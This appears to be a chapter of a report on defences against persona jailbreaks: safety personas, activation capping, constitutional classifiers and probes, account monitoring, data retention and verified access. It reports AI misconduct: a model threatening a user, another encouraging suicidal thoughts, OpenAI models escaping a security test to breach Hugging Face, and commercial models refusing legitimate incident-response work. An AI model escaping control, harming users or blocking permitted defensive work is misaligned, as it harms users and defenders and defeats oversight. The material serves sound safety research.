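If one role can make a model less cautious, another might make it more cautious. Hu and colleagues wrote a "Safety Monitor" persona and gave it to models the same way they gave them expert roles. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, the longest version of the persona raised the refusal rate for attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%, while the shortest raised it by only 8.9 percentage points. Refusals also rose on the two other safety benchmarks. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B took on an unrestricted character and began to threaten the user, but it refused the same prompt when it had the safety persona.

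The 17.7-point gain comes from a persona prompt, not from PRISM, the trained add-on that Hu and colleagues built to apply roles selectively. A company can therefore use this defence by adding a paragraph to its system prompt, without retraining anything. But the model still failed to refuse 29.1% of the attacks, and an attacker can counter the assigned role by giving the model a different one.

The persona also works only if the model already has safety training. The two R1 models that Hu and colleagues tested refused nothing with or without it, which they attribute to a later round of training on reasoning examples that contained no safety data. Models with more training on system prompts gained more safety from the persona, but expert roles also lowered their accuracy on MMLU more. A company that runs a technical assistant should therefore check whether a safety persona makes its answers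 less correct.

A test of a persona should include harmless requests as well as attacks, because a persona that made a model refuse everything would score 100% on the attacks. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on both, and the chat service's system prompt reduced harmful help while causing very few refusals of harmless requests. That prompt contains much more than a persona, so the persona's share of the effect is unknown.

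Developers can also try to change what happens inside the model. *HARC* describes a defence that ties the model's recognition of harm to refusal, addressing the weakened link that Chowdhury and colleagues measured under role-play. A stronger link could also make the model refuse a harmless request more firmly if the request registers as harmful, for example because it contains one of Xue and colleagues' refusal triggers.

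### Activation capping

Activation capping acts on the persona itself. Lu and colleagues set a minimum for how far a model's activation must lie towards the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default Assistant from other roles. At each chosen layer, and for every token, a program applies this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, τ is the minimum, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation onto the axis.

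Take an activation of (0.4, 2), an axis of (1, 0) and a minimum of 1:

⟨h, v⟩ = 0.4 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0.4

min(0.4 − 1, 0) = −0.6

h − v · (−0.6) = (0.4, 2) + (0.6, 0) = (1, 2)

The rule raises the component along the axis to the minimum and leaves the other component, which might represent the subject of the conversation, at 2. An activation of (1.7, 2) is already above the minimum, so the rule doesn't change it. Ordinary steering would add the same amount to both activations.

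To choose the minimum, Lu and colleagues measured a model's position along the axis in 912,000 replies, some as the Assistant and some in other roles. Of the four minimums they tried, the 25th percentile of these positions gave the best balance between safety and capability. Capping a single layer had too little effect, so they capped several neighbouring ones. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

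With these settings, harmful responses to 1,100 persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. The reduction is proportional, so success rates of 65.3% to 88.5% without capping would fall to roughly 26% to 35%. The same questions without a jailbreak produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time, so capping removes much of a persona's effect but far from all of it.

The researchers also tested whether capping reduced the model's abilities on four benchmarks: 541 problems in following instructions, 1,400 in general knowledge, 1,000 in mathematics and 171 in emotional intelligence. They found no overall loss, and some settings slightly improved some scores. However, they chose the settings using these same tests, so the balance may be somewhat worse on new ones. None of the benchmarks measures how well a model plays a character. Capping would probably have little effect on an engineer persona, which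 is already close to the Assistant, but it could easily make a ghost or a bard less vivid.

Capping can also help when nobody is attacking the model. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant while talking to a distressed user and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping reduced this harm. A jailbreak filter might miss such a conversation, because the user is not trying to deceive the model. But capping may miss a change like Zhong and Li's compliant persona, which hardly moves a model along the axis.

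The minimum has to suit the language of the conversation. In November 2026, Yoo and colleagues reported that the English setting for Qwen3-32B does not transfer to any of 30 other languages. Using the layers that Lu and colleagues had capped, they measured where the default Assistant lies on the English axis when it answers in each language. Only the English default lay above the minimum, so in the other languages the rule would alter the model's normal state even when nobody had asked it to play a role.

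Capping would generally intervene most strongly in ordinary conversations with speakers of languages that have little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues inferred this from the positions and did not test capping in the other languages, so it is unclear whether the extra intervention would make answers worse, safer or both.

The English axis is still useful in other languages. In nine languages, using it to steer Qwen towards the Assistant cut the rate of clearly harmful help under a role-play jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9% at the strongest setting. An axis from the conversation's own language did slightly better at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant at only one, where it was 1.8 percentage points. A developer could therefore start by measuring a separate minimum for each language, which takes only ordinary replies in that language, and decide later whether separate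 axes are worth the effort.

### Villains who shout

Safety training may also make models worse at legitimate fiction. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked 18 model configurations to play 800 characters from novels and other stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each prompt described the character and the scene. A language model then looked for moments when the performance did not fit the character and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score was:

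S = 5 − 0.5 · D − 0.1 · Dₘ + 0.15 · T

D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the highest severity, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character who speaks four times and has two lapses, with severities 3 and 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8. The last term makes up for the extra chances of error in a longer scene.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
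| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

The biggest drop, 0.43 points, came between flawed but good characters and egoists. The drop from egoists to villains was only another 0.09. Models therefore seem to have trouble portraying selfishness and scheming, even in characters who don't set out to hurt anyone. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning wrote this as a shouting match, with open insults and threats of violence. GLM-4.6, which played villains best overall, kept the two characters probing each other for weaknesses.

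Yi and colleagues attribute the models' weak portrayals of villains to safety training, which rewards models for being honest and helpful. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that the models replaced deceit with plain aggression. But the evidence comes mostly from how the models ranked. Claude Opus 4.1, which the researchers regard as strongly safety-trained, scored 2.48 for villains and ranked 16th, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which they do not present as unusually cautious, scored even lower. They did not compare a model with a version of itself that had less safety training, which would be much better evidence.

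On average, negative traits led to larger deductions than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16). But loyal moral paragons lost more points than cruel villains (3.43 against 3.33), so a conflict with safety training cannot explain every poor performance. Some villains may be harder to write. A schemer's plan, for example, has to stay hidden from the other characters while remaining consistent for the reader.

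Letting the models reason first did not help. Models that could run with or without reasoning scored an average of 2.57 for villains with it and 2.59 without it. All of these models date from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released several generations since. If the weakness persists, it will also matter outside novels. A company that uses role-play to teach its staff to recognise fraud needs a swindler who stays friendly and patient, and the models in this study tended to make villains lose their temper.

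## Classifiers, account monitoring and verified access

Published rules and safety training help only if the model applies them during a role-play or task, so developers add safeguards that can still work after a persona has misled the model. Classifiers, which are separate models or probes, check messages and answers for harmful content. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, and identity checks use evidence from outside the conversation instead of relying on what a user types.

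### One request and four checks

Suppose the owner of an online bookshop writes: "We expect five times our usual visitors on Saturday. How do I find out how many our web service can handle before it slows down?" The owner needs a load test, which sends artificial traffic to a site and measures how it copes. The request is dual-use, because the same traffic could take someone else's site offline. The owner could also ask for a scene in which Mara, the shop's engineer, runs the test. Either version can pass through four checks:

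1. Input check. A classifier scores the message. This one should score low, so the model answers. Above a set threshold, the system blocks the message or passes it to a less capable model.
2. Answer check. A classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. A plan that slowly raises the traffic on a test copy of the shop should pass. If the answer turned into a tool for flooding other people's sites, the system would cut it off, with or without Mara.
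3. Account review. Software summarises the account's conversations and looks for patterns. One load test for one bookshop is unremarkable, but an account that claims to own forty unrelated sites in a week is not.
4. Enforcement. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company can warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them or close their accounts. A block does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules, which protects a bookshop owner who sets off a classifier by accident.

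Companies also have milder options than blocking. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that adds instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects signs that a user may want spam or malware. The model still answers, but the instructions steer it away from the harmful part.

### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one classifier for messages and another for answers. Both were built from a constitution, a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. The allowed list for chemistry includes school lessons and the properties of household products. Listing what is allowed matters as much as listing what is blocked, because it limits false refusals.

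A model without safety training then wrote questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, varied the system prompts and added known jailbreak techniques, so the classifiers were trained on similar content in many different forms. The training data also included a large set of ordinary questions from contractors as examples of harmless use.

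The answer classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. It can stop an answer partway, so users do not have to wait for a check at the end.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. For the first, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. They set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000. Over an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. But this prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use.

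The second version covered chemical weapons and was practical to deploy. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of training, compared with 14% without classifiers. The protected model also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic on Claude.ai and needed 23.7% more compute. The long human test was run on a different version, so its results and this low refusal rate don't describe the same system.

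### Judging the question and answer together

A classifier can't judge an answer such as "Yes, but use twice as much" without seeing the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that checking messages and answers separately left gaps for this reason. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the conversation that led to it. This required 50% more computation, because a larger model now had to check every answer.

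To reduce the compute needed, Cunningham and colleagues added a lightweight first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because a flagged exchange is checked again, not refused. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first step that took little compute ruled out most candidates. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics such as biology, whereas theirs looks for jailbreak attempts.

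In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, which reads the activations that Claude computes anyway while it writes. At each token t, it calculates:

p = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ holds the activations from all layers, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the raw score into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not condemn a whole answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

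z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives a raw score of 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −3. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or 44%. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Two external classifiers agreed more closely, and combining them helped less.

The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

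| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate message and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

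The clearest result is that the final design uses roughly one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. The evidence that it protects better is weaker, because the testers found only one attack in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about 1.7 at the two-stage system's rate, so finding one is hardly evidence of an improvement over that system. They would have found about 3.7 at the older design's rate, so a real gain over that design is more plausible.

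Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The older design had a rate of only 0.073% when Cunningham's group rebuilt it, so most of the drop did not come from the new architecture. The final design had a slightly higher refusal rate than the two before it.

No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Their result applies to the two-stage system, not the final one, but it shows how much a claim of robustness depends on who did the testing.

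### Why a story makes less difference to a classifier

A classifier does not adopt a persona. It is trained to label text correctly, so the conflict Wei and colleagues described between following instructions and staying safe does not arise in the same form.

The classifier that checks answers looks for much the same content in a story as in a plain answer, since a reader can follow a usable method in Mara's scene just as easily. As with safe-completion training, it doesn't matter whether the user is really a novelist. Unlike the training, the classifier can stop an answer if the story leads the model to include such a method.

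Probes may have the further advantage of detecting harm even when role-play stops a model from refusing. Chowdhury and colleagues found that harm still registered in the activations of small open models in such cases. Anthropic's probe runs on Claude, so it is only an inference that the probe could use the same signal.

The framing can still have some effect on a classifier. The classifier is itself a neural network whose input includes the story, and it learns to ignore the framing mainly from examples. The headline results combine many kinds of jailbreak, so they do not show how much of the improvement applies to role-play.

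### When the same answer helps both sides

Judging content works best when the content would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, as with weapons. In cybersecurity, however, a tester and an intruder may need the same answer. In a post on the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides requests into four categories and explains how the classifiers should treat each one.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
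|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, denial of service, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, incident response | Allow, apart from mistakes |

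According to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. No classifier, however accurate, can establish a user's identity or authorisation from the conversation alone.

Anthropic also knowingly blocks some requests that are probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company calls this a safety margin and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a larger margin, a narrow jailbreak may get past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous, but more users with honest purposes have their requests blocked.

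Outside pressure can widen the margin further. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same software flaws, but it still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

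Better rules can help a classifier block fewer harmless questions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the system then switched to a weaker model in about 85% fewer cases. Users should notice the change mainly in health and school questions. Professional work in fields such as virology still went to the weaker model.

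A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for specialists. A hypothetical system that blocks 500 of a million requests has an average rate of 0.05%. If security analysts sent 5,000 of the million requests and received 400 of the blocks, their rate is 8%, while everyone else's is about 0.01%. The problem also occurs in practice. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

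### Patterns across conversations

Checking each exchange separately can miss misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. Anthropic therefore summarises individual conversations and analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse. The company also looks for unusual spikes in activity, compares its own data with outside reports and monitors forums where attackers meet.

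This kind of review is well suited to detecting false roles, because a lie that works in one conversation may contradict another. If a user claims to be a student on Monday, a bank's security chief on Tuesday and a contestant on Wednesday, a reviewer who compares the conversations has evidence that none of them contains alone. A reviewer can also find a role saved in the model's memory, like the fraudster's in the Talos logs.

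Google and Anthropic publish some of the findings in threat reports, which can help other companies recognise an attacker who moves to another model after a ban. Monitoring can also disrupt an attack outside the conversation, as it did when Google acted against the Iranian group TEMP.Zagros.

### Privacy and the right to look

Companies can look for patterns over weeks only if they keep the data. Many business customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) announced an exception from June 2026, requiring 30 days' storage for the company's most capable models on the grounds that some attacks show up only across many requests.

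By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in controlled circumstances, for example after an automated flag, and Anthropic records each instance in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Anthropic responded in September with a different arrangement. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans the data and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them. The system was still not generally available by early December. Until it is, eligible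 customers can use the models without data retention.

Leaving the review to the customer makes sense when the danger is a rogue employee or a stolen password, because the customer's security team wants to know about it. It is a weaker safeguard when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the people responsible for the misuse.

OpenAI offers zero retention to approved businesses and says its staff cannot see their conversations except where federal law requires it. It also announced Private Safety Processing, a system that would scan stored data and report the type of activity to OpenAI but not the content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that software must still read a conversation to scan it, even if staff cannot see it. Neither company had explained in detail how its new system would read conversations.

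Individual users have less privacy than these businesses. In 2025, The Stack reported that OpenAI would pass some prompts to human reviewers, and potentially to the police, if its team detected a risk of harm. This could affect someone writing a violent scene, since a reviewer may need to read more of the conversation to recognize the scene as fiction.

### Evidence in place of a claim

Verified access gives wider permissions to users whose identity or organisation a company has checked outside the conversation. An identity check takes more time than typing a claim, and a user who lies to pass it risks consequences, so the check should separate honest from dishonest users much better than a typed claim does.

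In the earlier router example, 950 honest and 50 dishonest users gave starting odds of 19 to 1. Suppose 190 of the honest users complete an identity check, but only 1 of the dishonest users gets through:

likelihood ratio = (190 / 950) / (1 / 50) = 0.20 / 0.02 = 10

odds of honesty after the check = 19 × 10 = 190 to 1

Giving verified users a full answer is now worthwhile if misuse does 50 times as much harm as honest use does good, but not if it does 5,000 times as much. The other 760 honest users gain nothing because they have not completed the check.

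Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) works in a similar way, with three tiers that each relax the cybersecurity safeguards on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations with a paid plan | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Organisations only, up to 25 users |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
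| Main checks | Photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and business details for organisations | Also evidence of professional testing work, and background checks on staff | An in-depth review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Evidence for Red Team Access has to come from a source Anthropic can check. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Smaller firms can combine business records, staff certifications and proof of recent work. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

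Anthropic also requires customers to take security measures, because an intruder who steals a verified account gains its permissions. Defense Access requires a second login step and access keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will require a login method that resists phishing and will no longer accept long-lived keys.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) prohibits some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage. It also requires data retention by default, so verified users accept more monitoring in exchange for more freedom. Under an earlier version, a legitimate tester could be turned down for reasons unrelated to honesty, including the laws of the country it works in, the risk that someone could force it to share its access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies.

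OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added tiers for people who provide more evidence that they are defenders. SecurityBrief reported in April that OpenAI was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on some security tasks.

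Under the business terms in use in August 2026, OpenAI asks applicants for a government-issued ID, basic company details and a description of their intended work. Approved companies can use its most capable models for dual-use security work, but only for defensive and authorised purposes. They can't share their access and must report any change in the information they gave. Giving false information is a breach of contract, and OpenAI can end access without a refund. A customer that breaks the terms may have to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim. OpenAI acknowledges that these measures will not prevent all misuse.

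Both programmes verify who the user is more reliably than whether a particular job is authorised. A certified tester can still attack a system without its owner's permission. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this confirmation is only the applicant's word. Work for clients needs separate approval. The companies rely on contracts and monitoring to cover what these checks miss.

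Developers can also give people the results of a model's work without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The user never prompts the model during the scan, so has no prompt in which to state a false role. This approach works only for tasks defined in advance, which seldom include investigations during an attack.

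### The refusals at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first asked leading commercial language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

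Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours rather than the days it would usually take. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen passwords and keys in the log left Hugging Face's systems.

Anthropic's published categories list log analysis and incident response as benign, so at least some of these refusals look like mistakes rather than deliberate policy. These requests are especially hard for a classifier that judges content, because the material a responder has to paste into a prompt can be the same material an attacker would write.

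The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models. According to OpenAI (2026), they had escaped from an internal security test run with reduced refusals and without the usual classifiers. Nobody had misled the models with a false role, so the incident is evidence about how safeguards hinder defenders, not about how well they stop people who lie.

Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the time security teams lose when safeguards built for the general public block legitimate work. Campbell and colleagues had already measured such refusals of student defenders' requests. Talos adds that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face mentioned no delay in its July disclosure and emphasised how quickly the analysis went. The company also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

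OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its verified-access programme and encouraging other defenders to apply. This should help if they apply before they need access. The attacker moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications in two days even in its fastest tier. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still face some refusals and blocks.

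### Open-weight models as a fallback

Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident occurs. Talos goes further and argues that security teams should control their own safeguards. It suggests measuring how often commercial models refuse their work, then choosing among several alternatives:

- A team can run a model on its own hardware, which gives it full control but requires scarce equipment and specialist staff.
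- It can rent computing from a provider that adds no refusals of its own, although dedicated capacity is often hard to get.
- It can keep a commercial model for most work and send refused requests to a smaller model under its control, but it may then have two systems to maintain.
- Companies in one industry can share a model. They would have to agree on its rules, and they might all need it at once during a large attack.

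A provider cannot monitor a model that someone else runs. This suited Hugging Face, which had sensitive data to protect, but it also helps attackers, because no company can close an account, compare conversations or notice that a claimed identity keeps changing. The Centre for Future Generations points out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release and that users can remove its safeguards with little effort.

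The effectiveness of safeguards on commercial models therefore depends partly on how far those models are ahead of open-weight models. Talos believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, a refusal by a commercial model hinders an attacker little, while a defender who has no alternative ready loses time. If the gap is still large, the refusal keeps the attacker from using a much more capable model, but a defender who switches to an open-weight model also loses some capability.

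Under Anthropic's rule for finding software flaws, Fable 5's classifiers should block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not easily find, but allow many searches that those models could already do. As open-weight models improve, the rule should let Anthropic allow more of this work for users who have not verified their identity.
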